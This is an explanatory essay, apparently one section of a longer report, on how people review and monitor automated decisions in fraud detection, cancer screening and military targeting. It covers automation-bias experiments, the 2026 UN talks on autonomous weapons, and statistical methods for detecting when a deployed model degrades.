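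### Fraud analysts and cardholders

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, studied fraud review at an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approved 82% of payments and declined 3%. Analysts reviewed the rest, plus some payments that the retailer's own rules selected. They therefore usually did not see payments that the model got wrong with high confidence.

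Three professional analysts reviewed 500 past payments in each condition, about 15% of which were fraudulent. When they could see the model's score, their average time per payment fell from 79 seconds to 51, and their accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, still below the 85% they would have reached by approving every payment. They caught about half of the frauds with or without the score. Accuracy improved because they declined fewer genuine payments, which made no significant difference to the money lost.

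Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested explanations, which listed the details that had pushed a score up or down. The explanations made the analysts slower and more confident but no more accurate. Explanations made of random details worked about as well as real ones.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment at the same retailer, in which three analysts' accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when they saw the score. But half of the payments in that test were fraudulent, more than three times the real share, and each of those two conditions covered only 200 payments. The later result is more believable, though in both experiments the analysts saw the data alone first and the scores afterwards, so practice may have affected the comparison.

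In the later study, analysts could also pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, who would typically investigate further or contact the customer. They passed on 5.9% of payments when working without the score and 2.2% when working with it. Passing on fewer payments saved time, but it also gave fewer customers a chance to correct a mistake.

Cardholders are often a better check than analysts, because they usually know whether they made the payment. In the first section's payment example, the model flagged 800 frauds and 4,995 genuine payments. Suppose the bank messages the customer about each flagged payment, customers confirm 80% of the genuine payments in time, and thieves confirm 5% of the frauds (invented figures). The bank avoids 3,996 false declines and lets through 40 frauds. At $5 per false decline and $100 per fraud, it saves about $20,000 and loses $4,000, before counting the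 cost of sending the messages and the annoyance to customers.

Cardholders can also report fraudulent payments that the model approved and no analyst saw, especially if the bank sends an alert after each payment. But a thief may have the customer's phone, and a scammer may persuade the customer to confirm a payment. Honest customers sometimes don't recognise a shop's legal name and may report a genuine payment as fraud. No one can correct a false decline they don't know about, so the bank should tell the customer at once and offer a way to release the payment.

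Reviewers in lung-cancer diagnosis and military targeting have no one like the cardholder, who knows whether the machine is right and can be asked. A patient can't feel whether a nodule is malignant. The people in a house wrongly nominated as a target know that it's a house, but the officer reviewing the target can't ask them.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Little experimental evidence exists on military reviewers, and most of it comes from civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

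The rate at which people switched answers after AI advice rose and then fell with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% for people with the least, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it. That is plausible, but these figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice questions right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

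Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong AI answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch if they were told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, whereas this made little difference to the civilians.

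Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice against the other group's 52%, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of this gap. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, since the number of trials suggests it includes people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

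People can defer to a machine even when a task simulates killing. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that participants reversed their judgments about who was an enemy when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

Real crews have also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A rule that people should always be more sceptical of the machine would not have prevented this.

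It is also unclear how long officers spend on each target. Early reports about Lavender, Israeli software that lists suspected fighters, described officers approving strikes within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, slower reviews would have helped less than a higher confidence threshold. In the United States, 20 people in an Army corps used a system called Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those staff probably did not check targets, but a smaller team has fewer people who might notice something odd.

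### What makes an override work

The three uses give reviewers very different chances to find an error:

| | Radiologist | Fraud analyst | Targeting officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Minutes | About a minute | Seconds to hours |
| Cases reviewed | Every scan, unless the software reads first | Mostly payments the model is unsure about | Only what the system nominates |
| Evidence beyond the software's output | The whole scan, earlier scans, the patient's history | The customer's answer | Sometimes none without new surveillance |

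People need enough time to check, but the evidence doesn't show how much. In the aircraft experiment, participants switched more often in harder rounds, but those rounds were shorter and also hid parts of the aircraft. More time isn't sufficient, either. Bernstein and colleagues note that their radiologists often took part on days set aside for research or administration. They were probably less tired than on a clinical shift, but they still followed wrong results. A practical approach is to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch at different speeds and set the workload accordingly.

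The evidence is stronger for giving reviewers independent information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. Evidence supplied by the software may not help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions, first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When the model's answer came with a source that supported it, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Judging by the reported results, the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers with supporting sources may simply have been more plausible. Even so, the result is a warning for targeting, where the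 officer may see only the image and database entry that the system selected. The officer also needs information from outside the system, such as a current list of schools and clinics.

Reviewers also need the authority to override the machine without being punished for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career when an organisation measures how many cases people process. Each phone call to check a payment makes it harder for an analyst to meet a quota of 60 payments an hour.

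Researchers disagree somewhat about whether accountability helps. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that people who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias. But Bernstein and colleagues found more false alarms when radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file (86.0% against 80.5%). They suspect that disagreeing on the record feels legally risky. Both could be right if reviewers check more carefully when they are responsible for the outcome, but tend to agree with the software when they are responsible only for disagreements. Supervisors should therefore also examine a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software.

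Training reviewers on the system's typical errors is sensible but largely untested. The cadets' results fit the idea that education helps, but the cadets had learned about AI in general, not about one program's faults. The nine-country survey suggests that a little knowledge could increase reliance. Dratsch's experiment built trust with ten correct suggestions, so training should probably include known failures, such as large masses that a nodule detector overlooks or a clinic that an old database lists as a barracks.

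The case for having reviewers judge before they see the machine's output is decent, but no controlled test here settles it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that appeared early, but the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes found benefits whether AI was used as a first or a second opinion. Judging first also doesn't prevent deference, which occurred in the aircraft experiments even though everyone answered before seeing any advice. A more certain benefit of judging first is that it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought beforehand.

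Making that record takes time, and it isn't possible with software that shows its marks from the start, as eyonis LCS does. A hospital could compromise by having radiologists read a random tenth of scans before the marks appear. Fraud analysts could do the same for a sample of payments. In targeting, where a wrong approval can't be undone, the officer should record a judgment first whenever possible, and a second officer should review any change from "civilian" to "military".

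### What override logs can reveal

An override log records when people reject the software's output, but the override rate alone can be misleading. Suppose the software gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 20. If 15 of the overrides correct real mistakes, five mistakes remain and the other five overrides add new ones, for a total of ten. If only five correct real mistakes, 15 remain and the reviewer adds 15, for a total of 30, which is more than the 20 there would be without review. The override rate is 2% in both cases.

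A useful log therefore includes the person's first answer, the software's output, the final answer, the time taken, the reason for any change and, once it is known, the correct answer. This lets a hospital count how often the software led someone to replace a right answer with a wrong one, or a wrong answer with a right one. The reasons help show whether the person checked the output or deferred to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that when trainee radiologists changed a mammogram's category after seeing AI output, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including a finding they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

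When software and a radiologist disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which was wrong. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared software with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one difference in 84% of them. A chest radiologist who reviewed the differences sided with the original report in all but two scans. Expert reviewers can also be wrong. In LungIMPACT, doctors later diagnosed 57 lung cancers in patients whose disputed X-rays had shown the experts nothing to act on. Some of those tumours may not have been visible at the time, but a hospital that treated the experts' opinion as final would not have counted any of them as possible misses.

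Logs can also be misleading if people choose when to use the software. In Germany's breast-screening programme, some radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag in their list before opening a mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They read the "normal" ones in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison of the two viewers would have been skewed because the AI viewer was used for easier cases.

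The most dangerous errors are software errors that the reviewer accepts, and they look the same as correct decisions in the log. An army in particular may never find them, so it depends most on planting known errors in exercises. With 100 planted errors, it can measure a 90% catch rate to within about six percentage points. Reviewers should not know which cases are planted, and planted cases should be rare enough that reviewers don't expect one in every batch.

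## How much human control should a weapon require?

Requiring a person to approve every strike would not by itself protect civilians, because an officer who misses most of the machine's mistakes adds little safety. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, nobody approves its individual strikes. Governments, campaigners and the Red Cross disagree about what should replace that approval.

### What each side wants

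US policy requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and determine that its use will be careful and lawful, but need not control it manually. A 2018 government paper deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because the right level of judgment may vary between weapons, places and even functions of the same weapon. The United States has also consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

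Some flexibility makes sense, since a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts for trucks need different rules. But a weapon can easily meet a standard that sets no minimum level of control. In a US military monograph, Deveraux (2026) describes the use of these weapons as a gap in Pentagon policy and proposes a framework of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. People would set the limits of each mission and answer for the missions they authorise.

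Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. In a United Nations transcript of talks on 3 September 2026, the coalition's speaker treats control as a set of measures that states must implement, including making sure people understand how a system works, so control doesn't have to mean approving every shot.

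The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out attacking a civilian bus that soldiers borrow, which is a military objective only while they use it and may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon arrives. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that such weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

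The restriction to tanks and radars would prevent many errors that occur when an object's use changes, but it would not prevent recognition errors. Software that mistakes a delivery truck for a launcher would attack it under either rule.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could spare civilians. A US government paper from March 2018, cited by the Congressional Research Service, argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to bystanders. A piece in The Cipher Brief argues that machines feel no fear, stress or fatigue and have no instinct to protect themselves, so they could hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the aerospace analyst Deptula argues that well-designed weapons in experienced hands could make the use of force more ethical,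 and that a ban would be counterproductive.

The *Vincennes* crew, who rejected correct information under extreme stress, fit this argument well. But the argument shows only that a good machine could do better than a frightened person. A weapon that can't tell farmers from fighters will still shoot farmers, even though it feels no fear. Software mistakes are also more likely than human ones to happen together. If 100 crews each misjudge 1% of civilian vehicles, they will probably misjudge different ones on different days, while one bad update can make 100 drones attack the same kind of vehicle at once.

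### Approving each strike or setting limits beforehand

The dispute over human control is narrower than the slogans suggest. Even governments that want strong rules accept that people needn't control a weapon constantly. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the last week of UN talks, the ICRC tells delegates that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. They can do this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

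Limiting a weapon's operating time, area and number of attacks can reduce the harm its errors cause. Suppose a group of drones wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines, and two such vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre. In one hour over one square kilometre, the drones would examine two civilian vehicles and make an expected 0.02 wrong attacks. In ten hours over 100 square kilometres, they would examine 2,000 and make an expected 20. If the drones must stop after two attacks until a person renews their authority, they can make at most two wrong attacks before that person steps in. The renewal is only a formality unless that person knows what the drones hit.

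A draft from December 2025 included a limit on the number of attacks, but the text under discussion that week left it out. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored.

The harder disagreement is over what should happen if conditions change after launch. Suppose a commander sends drones to hunt for launchers in an empty valley for two hours, and refugees start using a road there after the first hour. Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its mission plan and limits set before use, and objected to wording that might require a human determination for each use. Norway's delegate replied that a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not always. The law requires attackers to take constant care, which can mean reassessing an attack, and people must then be able to act on the new judgment.

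Pakistan's delegate made the same point by distinguishing between taking care and having the ability to control the weapon. A commander who planned diligently would comply with a rule that asks only for care, even if nobody could stop the weapon afterwards.

Norway and Pakistan have the better argument when missions are long. A commander sets limits using the information available at the time, and that information goes out of date. If the drones will have no radio link, the mission should be short enough, and the area isolated enough, that civilians are unlikely to arrive before it ends.

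### When there is no time to ask

Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person can't intervene meaningfully. This example, like the earlier one of ten missiles and one operator, is a sound objection to requiring human approval for every shot. But Norway's delegate said Norway's proposal did not require such approval. If the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point, which for air defence may be before the attack begins.

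The need for speed justifies more autonomy for some weapons than for others. An incoming missile is a military objective by nature, so even the ICRC's proposed restrictions would allow for automatic missile defence. A suspected weapons depot usually stays in place long enough for an officer to decide whether to attack it.

Jamming is a better argument for letting weapons attack without human approval. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where an enemy blocks communications. An army that requires human approval for each strike might be unable to use its drones there, while its opponent's drones keep flying. The Cipher Brief also describes a clear tactical advantage for armies whose weapons react faster than people can. That gives each side a reason to drop human approval if it expects the other to do so. This supports adopting a shared rule as well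 as building the weapons.

The evidence supports different levels of control for different targets. Crews could authorise missile defences in advance. For tanks and radars away from civilians, limits on area, time and number of attacks may be enough if tests support them. For people and buildings, an officer should approve each strike, because whether the target is lawful often depends on facts that sensors can't detect, such as who is inside or whether a soldier is trying to surrender. An army would miss some opportunities to strike under this rule, particularly when the enemy is jamming its radios.

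### Unreliable machines, or any machines?

Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in five of every 1,000 encounters and an autonomous weapon does so in one. Someone who objects to these weapons because they are unreliable should accept this one, at least in the conditions where testers measured those rates. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person would still object to it.

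Both objections come up at the UN, often in the same speech. Panama's delegate spoke of a "dangerous moral red line", but also of the need to know who is legally responsible when an attack breaks the law. The ICRC's case against weapons that target people relies heavily on concerns about unlawful attacks and proliferation. Better software could reduce the concern about unlawful attacks, but it might make proliferation worse because more armed groups would want a weapon that works well.

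Anyone who objects morally to letting a machine choose whom to kill has to explain why that is worse than using older weapons, such as landmines, that also kill without a person choosing the victim. One answer is that many states restrict or ban landmines for much the same reason. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* offers another by quoting the researcher Elke Schwarz, who argues that people can't keep control of morally important decisions made with AI unless they can clearly see its data and logic. A low error rate alone would not meet that standard.

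Reliability was the stated issue in a public dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Later that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be important for national defence, but argued that today's most advanced AI models aren't reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

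Judging by these statements, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about building such a weapon now than about who should decide. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should set military policy, and that an army can't depend on software whose maker may forbid a use. Anthropic can reasonably argue that a developer knows its model's faults, and that requiring uses to be lawful is a weak safeguard when US policy sets no maximum error rate. Better tests could show whether a model is reliable enough, but they couldn't settle whether a supplier should have a veto. Congress could settle that, and the Congressional Research Service lists restrictions on using these weapons without human involvement among the questions for Congress to consider.

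### What better testing could settle

Testers could check the claim that machines are more accurate than people by giving a weapon and a trained crew the same scenarios and counting how often each selects civilians as targets. To show that the weapon halves wrong attacks from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 civilian cases for each. The comparison could easily be unfair to either side. A crew in an exercise isn't afraid of dying, so the test wouldn't show the machine's supposed advantage of acting without fear. The machine's weaknesses might also stay hidden if the test range is more orderly than a battlefield. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation asked for tests that reflect how unpredictable real combat is.

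Tests can also measure reliability and, to some extent, predictability. A speaker from the University of Nottingham told the 3 September meeting that reliability is the probability that a weapon functions correctly, while predictability means that people can anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions. An old-fashioned landmine is predictable because it explodes when somebody steps on it, whether that person is a soldier or a child. A targeting model may choose correctly 999 times in 1,000 and still be unpredictable if nobody knows which kind of object will cause the next mistake.

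The Nottingham speaker defined traceability as recording a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them, and explainability as understanding them. Testers can check directly whether the records are complete. Explainability is harder to judge, and its benefit is less certain because explanations did not make the fraud analysts described earlier more accurate.

No test can establish how predictable a weapon must be. Singapore's delegate pointed out that the law concerns expected effects and doesn't require perfect prediction. The ICRC's delegate acknowledged that the measures it supports don't set a maximum area or duration. Two governments could therefore agree on a test result and disagree about whether to use the weapon. Tests would do even less to settle the moral objection to machines choosing whom to kill, because it applies even to a weapon with a perfect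 score.

### What the UN drafts say

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts (GGE) drafted "elements" for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), differs in several ways from the report the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026.

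| | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | "Functionally integrated" systems that can attack without an operator's intervention, even if nobody dies | Combinations of parts capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", to comply with international law | "Control and human judgment", to comply with the law of armed conflict |
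| Testing and understanding | States should test systems, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand their abilities and limits | People must be able to understand a system's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | No reference | No reference |

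The last row doesn't show the biggest dispute over testing, which was about the four terms. They entered the text after December, and by the draft of 7 July 2026 they were requirements for how the weapons operate, alongside testing in realistic and variable conditions. A new draft on 3 September dropped explainability, which Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted. According to Human Rights Watch, the other three terms were also gone by the time the group adopted its report the next night. On this point, the adopted text is therefore weaker than the July draft but not weaker than the December one.

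Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes that weakened the report. According to a United Nations transcript from 3 September, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the objectors' reason was that the terms had no agreed status in the law of armed conflict and no shared interpretation. It was fair to object to undefined terms, but the Nottingham speaker offered definitions that same afternoon, and the group could have adopted them instead of removing the terms.

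Little remains on testing. In den Bosch's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, describes safeguards that rely on people being able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. It's hard to see how anyone could gain that understanding without testing, but two states could do very different amounts of it and both claim to have done enough.

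Delegates fought over the reordering to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate said that the old phrase could lead readers to think of continuous human control. Pakistan's worried that "control" without "human" in front of it could come to mean control by the machine. Hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that it reads the phrase as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control. States that wanted a stricter requirement can point to the report's recognition that human control and judgment are necessary for compliance with the law, so both sides can claim that the text supports them.

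The chair also deleted a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair thought that "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, Germany and several other countries regretted the deletion. It matters for testing because a rule that covers only use takes effect only once the weapon exists and an army wants to use it.

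In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that the new definition no longer requires components to be functionally integrated. A sensor or an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could feed information into an attack, and might then need a legal review. That would help close the gap that the Pentagon's directive leaves for separate targeting software, though Sari doubts that states clearly intended this.

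### Two more years

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties, but the CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents can block negotiations.

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. A News reports that expert talks will continue for two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead.

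The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Nakamitsu is right that the group now has a definite task, which earlier discussions lacked. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026, and while the talks continue, armies will keep fielding new weapons under existing law and national rules.

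Russia has said it sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and it could block a binding protocol in 2028 as well. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. These states could write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

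## How would anyone notice that a system has begun to fail?

A targeting, lung-cancer or fraud model can pass every test before launch and still get worse in use. How soon anyone notices depends mainly on the label delay, which is the time it takes to learn whether a prediction was right. A self-driving car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can check its prediction within seconds, as the National Academies committee points out. Banks usually wait weeks for complaints, hospitals may wait a year or more for a missed cancer to surface, and an army that hits the wrong building may never learn of its mistake unless somebody investigates.

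### Early results look too good

Delay also skews early results, because the cases a system catches usually come to light before the ones it misses. Suppose a fraud model catches 800 of 1,000 frauds, and customers report only a quarter of the other 200 within a week. The bank then knows of 850 frauds, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 94% instead of 80%. If the true figure fell to 70%, the one-week figure would still be 90%. The bank should therefore compare each week's results with those of earlier weeks after the same delay, and expect a large fall in sensitivity to look small at first.

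The effect is much bigger in cancer screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on stored images from 115,973 British women and followed the women's records for 39 months. The software flagged 91% of the cancers that doctors had found at the original screening, but only 54% when the count included cancers found between screenings or at the next one, three years later. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the first screening, so the 54% figure probably exaggerates the software's mistakes. But doctors had found fewer than half of the 2,001 cancers at the original screening, and a hospital that stopped counting then couldn't have known how many of the others its software had missed.

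### How many cases it takes to detect a fall

Suppose a program normally finds 90% of lung cancers, and a hospital wants to know if this has dropped to 80%. The hospital collects *n* confirmed cancers and raises an alarm if the program found too few of them. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real drop to 80%.

With *n* cancers, the measured sensitivity varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ *n*) if the true value is 90% and √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ *n*) if it is 80%. To keep false alarms to 5%, the alarm level has to be 1.645 standard deviations below 90%. To catch a real fall 80% of the time, it has to be 0.842 standard deviations above 80%. Both conditions hold when

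*n* = [(1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1]²,

which is about 69 cancers. The alarm level is then about 84%.

If 1% of people screened have cancer, a hospital that does 2,000 scans a year needs about 6,900 scans, or three and a half years, to screen 69 people with cancer. It then has to wait for the last missed cancers to be diagnosed. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes about 250 cancers, or more than 12 years. By then the hospital would probably have replaced the software several times.

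A bank handling 100 million payments a year, with the 0.1% fraud rate used earlier, processes 69 fraudulent payments in about six hours, so nearly all of its wait is for complaints. A hospital has to wait for enough cases and then for the correct diagnoses. It can shorten only the first wait, by pooling its results with other hospitals. Twenty centres of the same size would together scan 69 people with cancer in about nine weeks.

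### Counting what goes in and what comes out

Because hospitals and banks find out late whether the system was right, they also track things they can measure immediately, such as how many cases it processes, what the inputs look like and how often it raises an alarm.

Hospitals can detect some failures by counting how often a program runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging programs that it built, mostly to measure organs and process images. Two of them fell to zero runs a week. In one case, staff had changed the label on a type of MRI scan, so the hospital's computers no longer sent those scans to the program. In the other, a change in the computer system had cut the program off. Before Mayo began formal monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such problems from radiologists who were waiting for missing results.

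Another Mayo program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing. Each crash looked like a separate problem until an annual review showed that most involved large images or thin slices from new CT scanners. When the program crashed, specialists had to draw the outlines by hand, which raised the typical turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. These crashes were visible, but a cancer detector that keeps running while missing more tumours produces no error message.

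A control chart helps people separate a real change in a count from ordinary variation. Suppose software normally flags 10% of scans, and a hospital does 100 scans a week. The weekly count has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3. A basic chart raises an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations from 10, so below 1 or above 19. The chart works for sudden jumps, but if the rate rises gradually to 15%, the next four counts might be 15, 14, 16 and 15, and none would trigger the alarm.

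A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses. Each week the hospital takes the running total, adds the new count and subtracts a reference value a little above normal, say 12. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

*S*(this week) = max(0, *S*(last week) + count − 12).

The same four counts give totals of 3, 5, 9 and 12. If the hospital has set its limit at 10, the alarm sounds in the fourth week. A lower limit would detect changes sooner but produce more false alarms. Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. Even with three-standard-deviation limits, 50 weekly charts would produce about seven a year.

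Changes in the alarm rate have exposed problems in breast screening. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a site where a routine upgrade to the mammography machines tripled the share of images that an AI program flagged, to nearly half. The upgrade had altered the images' contrast and processing, while the AI had stayed the same. A new threshold fixed the problem.

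Kelly and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Google's software silently at 12 London screening sites. After about two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the threshold using images from 2016, and the silent run took place in 2023. They raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software was still as good at ranking cancers above healthy cases, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have missed the problem. They also found that the mix of women varied so much from week to week that smaller changes would be hard to detect.

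Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested automatic monitoring on stored chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. For one trust, they used a separate CUSUM chart to track how often each of two commercial programs reported each type of finding, adjusting for patients' age and sex. Four findings triggered alarms. But each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 charts would produce one on average, and the study had no confirmed diagnoses to check the alarms against. For the other trust, the researchers lost the raw monitoring data because the platform kept it for only 30 days. This is too short for lung screening, where an investigator may need the records of a scan from two years ago.

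A chart also needs a sound baseline. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that commercial programs' sensitivity to brain bleeds was about 8 percentage points lower in clinical use than in validation studies. The studies covered different patients, so software faults may not explain the whole gap. But if a program performs worse than promised from the start, a hospital that uses the first three months as its baseline will treat poor performance as normal.

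### Why input drift is a poor guide to accuracy

Input drift is a change in the data a system receives, such as older patients, a new scanner or more online shopping. It is attractive to monitor because software can detect it without labels. But input drift doesn't always reduce accuracy, and accuracy can also fall without it.

If a hospital buys scanners that produce a wider black border around each image, a drift detector may flag every new scan, even though the lung program ignores the border and works as well as before. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting such problems, notes that many shifts do little harm and that most research on detecting them doesn't measure their effect on performance.

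If a barracks becomes a clinic but looks the same from above, a targeting model will receive the same image and give the same score, which will now be wrong. No method that relies only on inputs and scores can detect this error, because neither has changed, so someone has to provide new information about the building.

Even when a failure does change the inputs, the change can be hard to notice if the affected cases are rare. In the payment example from the first section, the model flags 800 frauds and 4,995 genuine payments per million. If thieves find a trick that halves its sensitivity, the total falls from 5,795 to 5,395, a drop of 7% that a busy shopping week could easily mask. In the scan example, a fall in sensitivity from 73% to 63% would reduce the number of people flagged from 964 to 954. Tracking the alarm rate is therefore a good way to detect extra false alarms, as in the mammography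 cases, but a poor way to detect extra misses.

Some newer methods try to estimate harm instead of change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes one based on disagreement between models. Roughly, if several models that agree on familiar data start to disagree on new data, the deployed model is probably less reliable on that data. The black borders shouldn't trigger this warning, because they don't affect any model's answer, but the method can't help with the clinic. It is useful for deciding when to collect labels, but it can't replace them.

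### Auditing cases the system did not flag

To measure misses, someone has to check cases that the system passed as normal. If radiologists read every scan anyway, a hospital can compare their reports with the software's output. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a 2025 study that interviewed 16 radiologists, found that comparing the two by hand was the most common form of monitoring. The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example in which disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between audits, which could prompt a review of those cases.

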